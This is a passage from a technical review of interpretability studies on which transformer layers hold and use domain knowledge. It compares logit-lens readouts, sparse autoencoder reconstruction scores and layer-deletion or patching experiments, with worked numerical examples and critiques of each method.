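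They also trained the model on texts about artificial intelligence, then on texts about culture and the humanities. The first stage raised both the attribute rate and the combined probability, with the largest relative changes in the early-to-middle layers. Both measures fell slightly after the second stage. The drop first became clear in the middle layers and grew towards the final layers. GPT-2 medium showed the same pattern more weakly.

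Sharma and colleagues describe this as forgetting that begins in the middle layers, but it would be safer to say that the forgetting first becomes visible there. The second round of training could change every layer, and the logit lens reads early layers poorly, so damage to layer 5 might not show until layer 20.

The attribute rate also may not measure knowledge. When Sharma and colleagues compared eight models, the rate at the last layer had almost no correlation with scores on questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about artificial intelligence. Their other measure, based on completing sentences from papers, correlated well with those scores.

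The layer-by-layer analysis uses only GPT-2 models, which date from 2019. Sharma and colleagues say the method does not work well on Llama-2, Llama-3.1 or OLMo-2, so they examined only the last layer of those models. The logit lens is a reasonable choice for GPT-2. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a test by a self-described beginner, found that the Jacobian lens ranked the model's next token worse than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. That test used far fewer texts than Anthropic did and mostly measured next-token prediction, where the Jacobian lens does badly anyway.

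### Answers that appear only at the end

Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, tracked the correct answer itself and got very different results. The study used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from people and models. For each question, Gao applied the logit lens after every layer and looked for the first layer at which the correct answer's first token ranked in the top ten.

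In Qwen2.5-7B, 702 of the 817 answers (85.9%) were not in the top ten at any layer before the last. The share was 93.4% in Pythia-6.9B, 89.8% in Gemma-7B and about 70% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 26.8% in Mistral-7B (27.1% in another of the paper's tables). Gao calls this pattern late crystallization and concludes that factual knowledge becomes explicit abruptly in the final layers.

As a control, Gao had the models label film reviews as positive or negative. The correct label failed to reach the top ten before the last layer for only 0.5% of reviews in Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0% in Mistral. Gao takes this to mean that late appearance is specific to facts. But the sentiment task always has the same two possible answers, so a model can rank both highly once it has identified the task, before it has classified the review. A better control would be a task that needs no factual recall but has thousands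 of possible answers. The contrast was also much weaker in Llama, where the figures were 49.5% for sentiment and 70.4% for facts.

The 85.9% figure may include many answers that never reached the top ten. If an answer doesn't reach the top ten before the last layer, Gao's method records it as appearing at the last layer, even if it isn't in the top ten there either. When Qwen2.5-7B had to choose among the answer options, it gave the correct one the highest probability only about 22% of the time, so for most questions Gao was tracking an answer that the model did not prefer. Counting only the questions that the model answers correctly would show how often a known fact appears late.

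The first token of an answer can also be a poor stand-in for a fact. Many TruthfulQA answers are full sentences, and if one starts with "The" or "No", we can learn little about the rest of the answer from that token's rank.

Gao repeated the analysis with a tuned lens and found almost the same share, 85.7%, which seems to rule out a fault in the logit lens. However, the two lenses give very different results for the answers that do appear early. The mean layer of first appearance was 27.3 of 28 with the logit lens and 25.1 with the tuned lens. Since about 86% of the answers count as layer 28 in both cases, the rest must have appeared around layer 23 on average with the logit lens and around layer 8 with the tuned lens. One possible reason is the tuned lens's constant b_l, which could push common opening words into the top ten whatever the question.

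Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and answer questions, lowered the share from 85.9% to 37.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. The training probably made the model prepare an answer sooner, rather than moving half of its facts to earlier layers. If so, Gao's measure depends heavily on how ready a model is to answer in the expected form.

### How both results can hold

Sharma and colleagues found relevant words in the middle layers, while Gao found that most answers did not appear until the final layers. The researchers used different models, but both results could be true of a single model because they looked for different things in different places.

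Sharma and colleagues accepted any of about 1,200 tokens and removed the common words that might outrank them. Gao looked for one particular token in the top ten and left the common words in. In the paracetamol example, a middle layer that ranks "fever", "pain" and "tablets" highly would have a high attribute rate, but it would fail Gao's test unless "15" was also in the top ten.

When an answer appears also depends on the token position examined. Sharma and colleagues read the stream at the end of the subject's name, while Gao looked for the answer to a complete question. The review of Anthropic's paper gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts without access to the later words that determine which will be useful. A lens could therefore show "basketball" there well before attention copies it to "of".

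This would also explain why Gao found that most answers did not appear until the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, even though Hochman and colleagues found that a name's tokens usually held enough information for the answer within the model's first few layers.

Finally, the residual stream can hold an answer in a form that a vocabulary readout doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues estimated that the word-like directions found by the Jacobian lens account for at most a tenth of the variation in Sonnet 4.5's activations. When they removed the strongest of these directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was likely to output, the model's score on MMLU exam questions hardly changed, so it evidently didn't need the removed content to answer them. Armstrong and colleagues were able to read correctness before the last layers, which also supports this view, although their prompts already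 contained each candidate answer.

An answer's late appearance in the model's vocabulary is weak evidence that the late layers store the fact, because the model could also have recalled the fact early and turned it into a token at the end.

### Differences between models and between fields

Results from one model may not carry over to another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to ten models from seven families and found that the probabilities of answer tokens changed differently with depth across models. In the four models they plotted together, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers started low and began to rise at the same layer. The late rise on a graph like Gao's may therefore show where possible answers of any kind, true or false, start to become more probable.

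Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa, a method that compares the last layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability rose between the two. It relies on true answers gaining more probability than false ones. With the best settings they found, DoLa improved accuracy on TruthfulQA in two of the ten models, the original Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B. It made no difference in five and lowered accuracy in three, including Qwen 2 7B, which fell from 39% to 37%. Gao found that DoLa raised accuracy in the newer Qwen2.5-7B from 22% to 28%, but from a much lower starting point.

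It is also unclear why Mistral differs so much from the other models in Gao's study. Gao suggests that the cause may be sliding-window attention, which lets each token draw only on a limited stretch of the text before it, but did not test this. Mistral 7B's window is 4,096 tokens, far longer than any TruthfulQA question, so it should make no difference here. Even in Mistral, the answers that appeared before the last layer did so at about layer 24 of 32 on average, a relative depth of 0.75.

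The middle-layer account also predicts that answers appear in the same way in every field. Gao made a rough comparison using 1,200 MMLU questions in 24 subjects, again with Qwen2.5-7B. The share of answers missing from the top ten until the last layer was 99.1% in science and mathematics, 98.0% in the humanities and 97.2% in the social sciences. These shares are similar, but the measure could hardly have shown a difference because nearly every answer fell into the same category. A sharper test would track each answer's rank through all 28 layers, separately for medicine and law, using only questions the model gets right.

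## How well can activations on domain text be reconstructed at each depth?

A vocabulary readout shows only the part of an activation that resembles words the model might output. To examine the rest, researchers learn a dictionary of common activation patterns from general text and try to reconstruct each activation from a few of them. If the dictionary reconstructs a layer's activations well on ordinary web pages but badly on medical text, those activations may carry structure specific to medicine. If the middle-layer account is right, this extra error should peak in the middle layers and then fade.

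### Rebuilding an activation

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. From an activation x it computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's entries, and f lists how strongly each one is active. The function σ sets small values to zero, so the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of a few entries plus a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active entries)

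where λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The standard score is the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = total of ‖x − x̂‖² / total of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation and the totals run over all tokens. The variance explained is 1 − FVU.

Suppose the stream has two numbers, one for illness and one for doses, and four medical tokens have the activations (4, 0), (0, 0), (4, 2) and (0, 2). A general dictionary with an entry for illness but none for doses gets the first number right and always gives the second its average, 1. The squared error is 1 per token, or 4 in total. Each activation's squared distance from the average, (2, 1), is 2² + 1² = 5, or 20 in total. The FVU is 4/20 = 20%, so the dictionary explains 80% of the variance even though it has lost everything about doses.

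Papers don't all use the same formula. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) divides by the squared length of x instead of its squared distance from the average. The squared length is 40 here, so the same reconstruction would explain 90%.

A second score, loss recovered, measures how much the errors matter to the model. The experimenter puts x̂ in place of x, lets the later layers run, and measures the loss L on the next token (lower is better):

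loss recovered = 1 − (L_rebuilt − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_zero is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. If the loss is 2.0 with the original activation, 2.4 with the dictionary's reconstruction and 10 with zeros, the dictionary recovers 95% of the loss increase caused by zeroing. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the average activation instead of zeros, which is a harder baseline. If that baseline gave a loss of 6, the score would fall to 90%.

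### A medical dictionary at one layer

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries on medical text alone and compared them with general dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. They used the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Their data contained about 195,000 questions and answers (50 million tokens), with 183,000 of the questions taken from medical entrance exams.

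The medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance than general ones with similar numbers of active entries, and recovered more of the loss. Their entries were also more specific. One responded to infectious mononucleosis and another to the sense of taste, while on the same text one general entry responded to the word "often" and another to "a" and "an".

O'Neill and colleagues then fitted a linear map to predict the remaining error in the 9B model from the original activation. The map predicted less of the medical dictionaries' error than of the general dictionaries' error, which suggests that the general dictionaries had missed more linear structure. After the predicted error was added back to each reconstruction, the medical dictionaries left a higher share of the activations' total variance unexplained. This means that their nonlinear remainder was larger, although the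 paper describes it as smaller and more purely nonlinear.

Some of the gain may come from the exam format rather than the medical content. O'Neill and colleagues put every question into a uniform format, with the options and the correct answer, so a dictionary could improve by learning that format. Training a dictionary on law exams in the same format would have shown how much of the gain this explains. They also describe no held-out test set, so the medical dictionaries may have had an advantage from being scored on their own training text.

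The study provides little evidence about depth because it measured only layer 20 in each model, at a relative depth of about 0.8 in the 2B model and 0.5 in the 9B model. General dictionaries missed medical structure in both, but we can't tell whether they missed more of it in the middle of either model. The result also doesn't show which layer added that structure, because the residual stream accumulates the outputs of all earlier layers.

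### Other fields, in late layers

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov et al., 2025) scored general dictionaries on several kinds of text. It used one late layer each from Qwen-2.5-7B (relative depth about 0.86) and Llama-3.1-8B (about 0.78).

| Text | Variance explained, Qwen | Variance explained, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 71.9% | 67.2% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 66.8% |
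| Chemistry | 57.1% | 55.1% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 65.7% |

In both models, chemistry was clearly harder to reconstruct than general text, while UN debates were almost as easy. We would not expect such a gap for chemistry at these depths if late layers treated all fields alike. The Russian scores show how much the result can depend on the dictionary. The researchers trained the Qwen dictionary on educational web pages, but the Llama dictionary came from Llama Scope, which used more varied text. The difference in Russian scores may therefore come partly from the dictionaries' training data rather than from the models. Similarly, a small gap for medicine could simply mean that the general text contained a lot of medicine.

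Koriagin and colleagues then froze each general dictionary and trained a second one, with only 1,024 entries, to reconstruct the first one's errors on one kind of text. Adding the two reconstructions raised the variance explained on chemistry to 71.6% in Qwen and 70.2% in Llama, about the same as on general text, and barely changed the scores on general text. One new entry responded to oxygen in chemical contexts, while the most similar entry in the general dictionary was about numerical thresholds.

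### Evidence from several depths

No published study appears to have measured the gap in reconstruction quality between domain and general text at every layer, although the dictionaries needed have existed since 2024. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released dictionaries for every layer of the 2B and 9B models and measured how much their reconstructions raised the model's loss on different kinds of text. The increase was smallest for mathematics and largest for multilingual European Parliament proceedings, but the paper did not break this comparison down by layer. Dictionaries from He and colleagues cover all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but they were scored on held-out text from the same general mix they were trained on.

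*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closest to a comparison by both field and depth. Its method adds entries to a dictionary until new text produces only activations similar to those already covered, so the final size measures how varied the activations are. The table gives the dictionary sizes for Gemma 2 2B.

| Text | Depth about 0.2 | Depth 0.5 | Depth about 0.8 |
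|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 58 | 73 | 89 |
| Mathematics | 50 | 62 | 54 |
| Code | 44 | 42 | 42 |

Of the three kinds of text (chat, code and mathematics), only mathematics peaks in the middle layers. The difference between chat and code grows with depth, which doesn't fit the idea that late layers treat every field alike. But these sizes measure variety rather than reconstruction error, and the three kinds of text differ in style and length as well as subject.

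### Errors that have little to do with the field

A peak in reconstruction error at the middle layers would not by itself support the middle-layer account, because reconstruction can be hardest there even when all the data come from one field. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) examined a small model of clinical event sequences. Its dictionaries explained almost all the variance at the input, 86–88% at the output, and the least at layer 6, with layers numbered 0 to 9. To show that a peak is specific to medicine, a study must compare medical text with other text at the same layer.

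The size of activations also changes with depth, by orders of magnitude according to Lieberum and colleagues, so raw squared errors from different layers are not comparable. Dividing by the variance corrects for this but causes a problem when comparing fields. If all the texts in a field are similar, their activations vary less, and the same error makes up a larger share of the variance. Suppose the four tokens in the example had been (3, 0), (1, 0), (3, 2) and (1, 2). The dictionary would make the same errors, but the total variance would be 8 instead of 20, and the FVU would rise from 20% to 50%. This problem may affect Koriagin and colleagues' comparison of chemistry with web text. It doesn't affect comparisons of two dictionaries on the same text, such as O'Neill and colleagues' main result.

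Activations on unusual text of any kind can be hard to reconstruct. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that adding typing errors to text raised the reconstruction error in GPT-2, even though typing errors add no expertise. Rare words probably have a similar effect. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained one dictionary further on web text related to physics and another on general web text. The physics dictionary had entries for many more of the rare tokens in physics papers. They did not measure the error on each token, so it is unclear how much of a field's gap comes from rare words, or whether a rare cookery term is easier to reconstruct than a rare medical one.

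Text length also affects reconstruction error. Lieberum and colleagues found that the error was close to zero on the first few tokens of a text and then rose, so short exam questions will tend to have a lower average error than long court judgments.

The most serious distortion in reconstruction scores comes from a few very large activations, which early MLPs write at certain tokens, often the first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction gets an excellent score even if it misses much of the rest. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the paper's dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

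If w is the direction's share of the variance and the dictionary rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

FVU outside the direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

In the original example, multiplying the first number of every token by 10 would raise the total variance from 20 to 1,604. The error would stay at 4, so the FVU would fall from 20% to 0.25%, even though the dictionary would still capture no information about doses.

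This could produce a false pattern over depth, because the direction's share changes from layer to layer. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a share of 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 (relative depths of about 0.2 and 0.5) but only 11% at the last layer. If a dictionary missed 20% of everything else at all three depths, its total FVU would be about 1.3% at the first two and 18% at the last. A researcher who looked only at the total would think the late layers held far more unfamiliar structure.

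Not every published score has this problem. For the original Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the main direction was typically 1.02–1.05 times the total. Before they removed the extreme activations, it was 2.1 times the total for Gemma Scope 2, which covers the newer Gemma 3 models, and 98.8 times for Qwen Scope. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) avoids most of the distortion by rescaling every activation to the same length before scoring.

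### Dictionaries for base and fine-tuned models

Another approach is to test whether a dictionary still works after the model is fine-tuned. He and colleagues applied their Llama dictionaries to the model's instruction-tuned version and found no significant loss of quality except at the last layer. Lieberum and colleagues did the same with Gemma 2 9B at three depths. Dictionaries from the base model preserved the tuned model's predictions almost as well as dictionaries trained on the tuned model itself, but left noticeably more variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that tuning mostly changes how strongly existing features are active, and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. Both studies used models tuned for chat, so we can't tell from them whether medical training would have the same effect.

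A crosscoder is a joint dictionary for two models. It uses one list of active entries for both models but gives each entry a separate direction in each. If an entry's direction has almost no length in the original model, the entry seems to be new in the tuned one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) applied a crosscoder to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model and Meditron3, a version with further medical training. It found that a common way of enforcing sparsity can make an entry look new when the original model already had it.

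Crosscoders can also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several designs on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Its own design, which reserves some entries for differences between the models, found the change in all ten, while the earlier designs found it in four to six. We have learned little about depth from crosscoders so far, partly because researchers often train them at a single point in the stack. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), for instance, used only middle layers. Swapping layers between the base and tuned models is a more direct way to find where they differ.

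Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is useful. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries for fine-tuned models had lower errors on average than those for base models, but the base models' dictionaries were far better at detecting AI-written text.

### Measuring the gap at every layer

Koriagin and colleagues' second dictionary suggests a practical way to measure the gap. At each layer, an experimenter would freeze the general dictionary and train three small ones on its errors: one with medical text, one with legal text and one with more general text. The medical gain at layer l would be

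gain_l = FVU of the general dictionary − FVU with the medical dictionary added

with both scores taken on the same held-out medical text. The dictionary trained on more general text is the control, since extra entries of any kind may reduce the error. Before scoring, the experimenter would remove the dominant direction and the first token of each text. Reporting rare and common words separately would show whether the gain was mostly a matter of vocabulary.

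Repeating this separately on each layer's attention and MLP outputs would show which layer adds the structure. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope already provide general dictionaries for these outputs. If the middle-layer account is right, the medical gain in these outputs should peak in the middle layers, and in the late layers the legal dictionary should help with medical text about as much as the medical one does.

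## Which layers does a correct domain answer depend on?

To test whether a model uses the information that probes, vocabulary readouts and dictionaries detect in a layer, experimenters change something inside the model during a run and see whether its answer changes. If the middle-layer account is right, damaging the middle layers should make answers worse in some fields more than others, while damaging the late layers should affect all fields about equally.

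### Restoring one state at a time

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential version called causal tracing and applied it to GPT-2 XL. Causal tracing compares three runs of the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

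In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter saves all the activations. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's name, at three times the usual spread of such vectors, and the model will probably get the answer wrong. The restored run has the same noise, but the experimenter puts back the clean stream at one token after one layer, and the model continues from there. If P is the probability of the correct answer in each run, then

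total effect = P_clean − P_corrupted

indirect effect = P_restored − P_corrupted

Suppose a model gives "15" a probability of 60% in the sentence about the paracetamol dose, and 10% with noise added to "paracetamol". If restoring the stream at that word after layer 8 raises the probability to 40%, the total effect is 50 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30.

The average total effect in GPT-2 XL was 18.6 points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring the stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points at layer 15 of 48, a relative depth of 0.31. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring the stream at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the stream there already contains the answer.

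The peak at layer 15 shows where the name's token holds useful information that attention has not yet copied to later tokens. It doesn't show that layer 15 stores the facts, because the restored stream includes the output of all earlier layers. Restoring the stream at a much later layer has little effect, because attention has by then copied information from the corrupted name to the rest of the prompt.

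Meng and colleagues tested whether the MLPs supply that information by keeping the MLPs at the name's last token in their corrupted state while restoring the stream. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. This suggests that the MLPs in between are essential. Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs identify the subject and add stored facts about it, and that attention in higher layers copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

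Causal tracing can only find the processing that the noise disrupts. With noise on "paracetamol", it would show where the model processes the drug's name, but not where it uses "for a child" or the units. Meng and colleagues also didn't compare professional fields, so their results don't show whether late layers process medicine and law in the same way.

### From the name to the end of the sentence

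*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how facts move between tokens. Hochman and colleagues summarise this and related work by describing recall in three stages. First, early attention gathers information from a subject's multi-token name into the name's last token. Early MLPs then add many facts about the subject to that token. Finally, the last token of the prompt, which by then encodes what is being asked, uses attention to extract the matching fact.

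On this view, an answer depends on early layers at one token and later layers at another. Hochman and colleagues also cite evidence that when the question's wording comes after the name, deeper layers can recall facts at those later tokens.

In their own experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, they looked for the smallest set of layers that the name has to pass through. They ran each prompt again with a different name, such as Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel. They then passed Merkel's stream through a few chosen layers and gave Gates's activations to all the layers in between. If the model still gave Merkel's mother tongue as German, it didn't need the layers in between.

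The average set had about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen3. In Llama, two thirds of the sets had no gaps, so for most facts the answer depended on every layer up to the point where it became available. But in Qwen3, 78.6% of the sets skipped at least one layer.

The output of these layers was usually necessary but often not sufficient. When the researchers replaced it with Gates's stream from that point on, both models lost the answer in more than 99% of cases. When they kept only the output and used Gates's activations in all earlier layers, Llama failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen3 in 56.1%. In those cases, information must have moved from the name to later tokens before the name's processing was complete.

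### Skipping a layer

Deleting a layer is simpler than patching. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the experimenter can leave out that output and pass the stream on unchanged.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did this to Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten school maths problems. They measured how much skipping one layer changed the work of each later layer:

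change in layer m = ‖c_m − c̃_m‖ / ‖c_m‖

where c_m is what layer m normally adds to the stream and c̃_m is what it adds when the earlier layer is missing. If a layer normally adds (3, 4) and now adds (3, 1), the change is 3/5, or 60%.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the stack changed what later layers computed a lot. Skipping one in the second half had a much weaker effect on later layers, but affected the model's predictions about as much. When layers were skipped only for the tokens up to a certain point, skipping those in the second half had almost no effect on the tokens after that point, except for a few layers at the very top.

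Csordás and colleagues concluded that the first half of the model's layers gathers and combines information, while the second half refines the prediction for the current token. This fits the three stages of recall. Any information about paracetamol that is used at later tokens should be in the residual stream at that word by about the middle layer.

The second half of the layers may not do the same work for every field. Refining a prediction from "some number of milligrams" to "15" may require knowledge of paracetamol. Ten maths problems can't show whether the layers that make this refinement would also help with a legal question. The researchers also reported the largest change across all tokens and prompts, so a layer that matters only occasionally can look very influential.

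Another of their experiments supports comparing models by relative depth. They trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and the best matches were between layers at the same relative depth.

### Why deleting a layer can mislead

A layer may be necessary because it puts information into a format that later layers can use, even if it adds no knowledge. Take the two-number stream from the logit lens example, in which the first number favours "fever" and the second favours "15". Suppose an early layer retrieves the dose but writes the numbers in the wrong order, as (2, 0.5), and a later layer swaps them to give (0.5, 2). "15" then wins by 4 to 1, but if we skip the later layer, "fever" wins by the same margin. This doesn't show that the later layer stored the dose, which is still in the stream. Skipping that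 layer would scramble answers about contract law too.

Something similar probably happens when researchers delete the first layer. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer acts as an extension of the input vectors, so without it the later layers receive activations unlike their usual inputs. Swapping the last two layers also ruined the predictions of Pythia models, though GPT-2 models largely kept theirs. The layers in between were much more robust, and swapping two neighbouring layers did less damage than deleting one.

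This suggests that most layers in the middle of the stack share roughly the same format. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), an Anthropic study, gives more evidence for this. Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of some individual neurons, the small units that make up an MLP, to other layers. They found that a neuron's output kept about the same meaning across most layers. Deleting a layer is therefore most likely to break the format near the two ends of the stack, so a large drop in accuracy there is the weakest evidence of stored knowledge.

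Patching in activations from a similar prompt avoids part of this problem, because the replacement comes from the same layer and so has the right format. Hochman and colleagues did this with Gates's activations, but they also fed one layer's output directly into a layer several steps higher. Some of the layers they found necessary may therefore only have been converting formats.

Deleting a layer can also hide its importance if other components take over its role. Earlier work cited by Hochman and colleagues calls this the "hydra effect".

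### How the choice of test changes the answer

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time and tested the models on a range of tasks. They concluded that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers, while reasoning relies heavily on deeper ones. The table shows some of the supporting results.

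| Task and model | How the model answers | Layers whose removal did most damage | Largest drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag), Llama-3.1-8B | Picks an option | Early | About 30 points |
| Maths questions (MathQA), Llama-3.1-8B | Picks an option | Early, with some damage into the middle | About 6 points |
| Finding the value that goes with a key, Llama-3.1-8B | Picks an option | First few | About 80 points |
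| School maths problems (GSM8K), Llama-3.1-8B | Writes out a solution | Shallow and middle | 60 points or more |
| School maths problems (GSM8K), Qwen3-8B | Writes out a solution | Several, including layers 6, 23 and 35 of 36 | More than 50 points |

None of these tasks tests knowledge of a professional field. Song and colleagues count HellaSwag and MathQA as knowledge tasks, but HellaSwag mainly requires common sense and MathQA requires calculation. Finding the value for a key involves matching items rather than recalling facts about medicine or law. The large drops in the first few layers could also come from a broken format.

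The results for reasoning are inconsistent as well. In Llama, solving maths problems depended most on shallow and middle layers, which doesn't fit the paper's overall conclusion. In Qwen3-8B, removing certain individual attention heads in layer 35 lowered accuracy by about 60 points. This is the last or second-to-last layer, depending on how the paper numbers them. Song and colleagues call these reasoning heads, but without the same test on ordinary text, we can't rule out that the model needs them for output of any kind.

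Song and colleagues tested both models on the same MMLU questions in several ways, and the layers that seemed important depended on the scoring method. Only the earliest layers seemed important when they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, but removing middle and deep layers also substantially hurt performance when the models had to generate an answer.

They attribute this to multi-step reasoning and the need to keep a long text coherent, but a simpler explanation is that small errors add up. Suppose that after we remove a layer, each token the model writes has a 99% chance of being acceptable. A one-letter answer would be acceptable 99% of the time, but a 100-token answer would have no errors only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. The same medical knowledge could therefore seem to depend on early layers when tested with a multiple-choice exam and on all the layers when tested with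 a written treatment plan.

One comparison suggests that deeper layers do help with recall. Llama-3.1-8B lost less accuracy from layer removal when science questions came with supporting evidence, and the evidence helped most when middle or deeper layers were removed. If those layers normally help recall the missing fact, the model should need them less once the fact is in the prompt. However, the evidence may also have made the model more confident in the right answer, so that the same damage changed fewer answers.

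### Do late layers differ by field?

The strongest evidence against generic late layers comes from *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, which used a method that copes better with backups. Suppose layers A and B can each supply the dose without the other. Removing either one changes nothing, so deleting one at a time would suggest that neither matters. The study instead calculated a measure from game theory called the Shapley value. For two layers, it is

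value of A = ½ × [(score with A alone − score with neither) + (score with both − score with B alone)]

If the model scores 1 when it gets the dose right and 0 otherwise, the value of layer A is ½ × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = ½. Layer B has the same value, so each layer gets half the credit. With more components, the calculation averages over many combinations of intact and removed components.

The researchers applied this to all 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight in each of its 32 layers. These experts replace the MLPs, so the study didn't measure the role of attention. Naming the capitals of 20 countries depended mostly on the first and last layers, while arithmetic relied heavily on the middle ones.

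The study also compared which experts mattered for different tasks. In the first six layers, the pattern of contributions was similar for all tasks. In the remaining 26, it was similar for tasks in the same domain, such as addition and subtraction, but very different across domains. Those 26 layers start at a relative depth of about 0.2 and include the whole middle of the stack, so the correlations alone don't show that the last few layers are specialised. But the last layers also contributed heavily to the capitals task, and the two results together make it unlikely that late layers do the same work for every task.

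The experts may specialise more by type of answer than by field. The answers are city names in the capitals task, numbers in the arithmetic task and language names in the third task. An expert that helps produce city names could be equally useful for geography, history and news.

Keng and Sun avoided this problem by asking the same kind of two-option question about jargon in medicine and in materials science. They scored each component by using only its direct contribution to choose the answer. The best of the nine components that worked in both fields was an attention head in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at a relative depth of about 0.6. It scored 76.9% on materials science jargon, slightly above the whole model's 73.9%. It scored 56.2% on medical jargon and 50.5% on general reading questions, where guessing gives about 50%.

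These upper-middle components therefore seem to respond to technical terms in general, not only medical ones. This fits poorly with the claim that the middle layers do domain-specific work. Keng and Sun suggest, but did not test, that the final layers format the answer. If so, that would support the other half of the middle-layer account.

A component's high score also doesn't mean that the model depends on it. When Keng and Sun removed the top components for spotting medical jargon, accuracy fell only slightly, much as it did when they removed random ones. But when they removed the top 20 components for choosing the right definition of a medical term, accuracy fell to the 20% expected from guessing, while removing random ones did much less damage. The top four were in layers 17, 26, 29 and 31 of 32, so the model depended on some late components for this task. Those components may have supplied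 medical meanings, selected the answer letter, or both.

An example from Shone and Dunlap makes it harder to classify layers as generic or domain-specific. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at a relative depth of about 0.9, adds "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is useful in both computer security and religion, but it would not help with most questions in either field.

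If many late neurons work this way, the late layers may be organised more by words than by fields. Questions in medicine and materials science would share late components when both answers are "yes", but not when the answers are "paracetamol" and "graphene". This could explain why late experts looked specialised in Mixtral, where the tasks had different kinds of answers, while Keng and Sun's ranking suggests a general answer-formatting stage.

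### Many neurons and several paths

Even within one layer, a fact rarely depends on a single neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and they contributed to the answer through several paths.

This supports an earlier finding in *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) that models recall facts through several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up on the correct answer. For example, when a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of", one component might raise the scores of words connected with Rome and another might raise the scores of country names, so both would raise the score of "Italy".

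When many neurons add to an answer's score, the model can lose several of them and still give that answer. Suppose the correct answer, "15", gets its score from five neurons that each add 1, and the next best answer scores 2.5. Removing any two neurons leaves "15" with a score of 3, so the model still answers correctly. Removing a third lowers the score to 2, and the answer changes. If we check only the final answer, no neuron seems to matter when we remove each one on its own, but whichever neuron we remove third seems decisive when we remove them one after another.

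Whole layers can be redundant too. Hochman and colleagues found backup sets of layers for most facts, and in about a third of the prompts they could join the beginning of one set to the end of another and still get the right answer. The depth of the backups depended on the method. When they gave the skipped layers a copy of the name's own earlier stream instead of Gates's activations, the average backup in Llama ended near layer 18 rather than layer 14. It is unclear whether the model ever uses these backups without intervention.

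A fact usually can't be assigned to a single layer. During recall, early MLPs add facts about a subject at the tokens of its name, attention carries the relevant fact to the end of the prompt, and late neurons make particular words more likely. Each step can involve several layers, and different facts can use different ones. Damaging one layer to remove a fact may therefore leave other paths to it intact, and tracing a fact to a layer doesn't by itself show that editing that layer will work.

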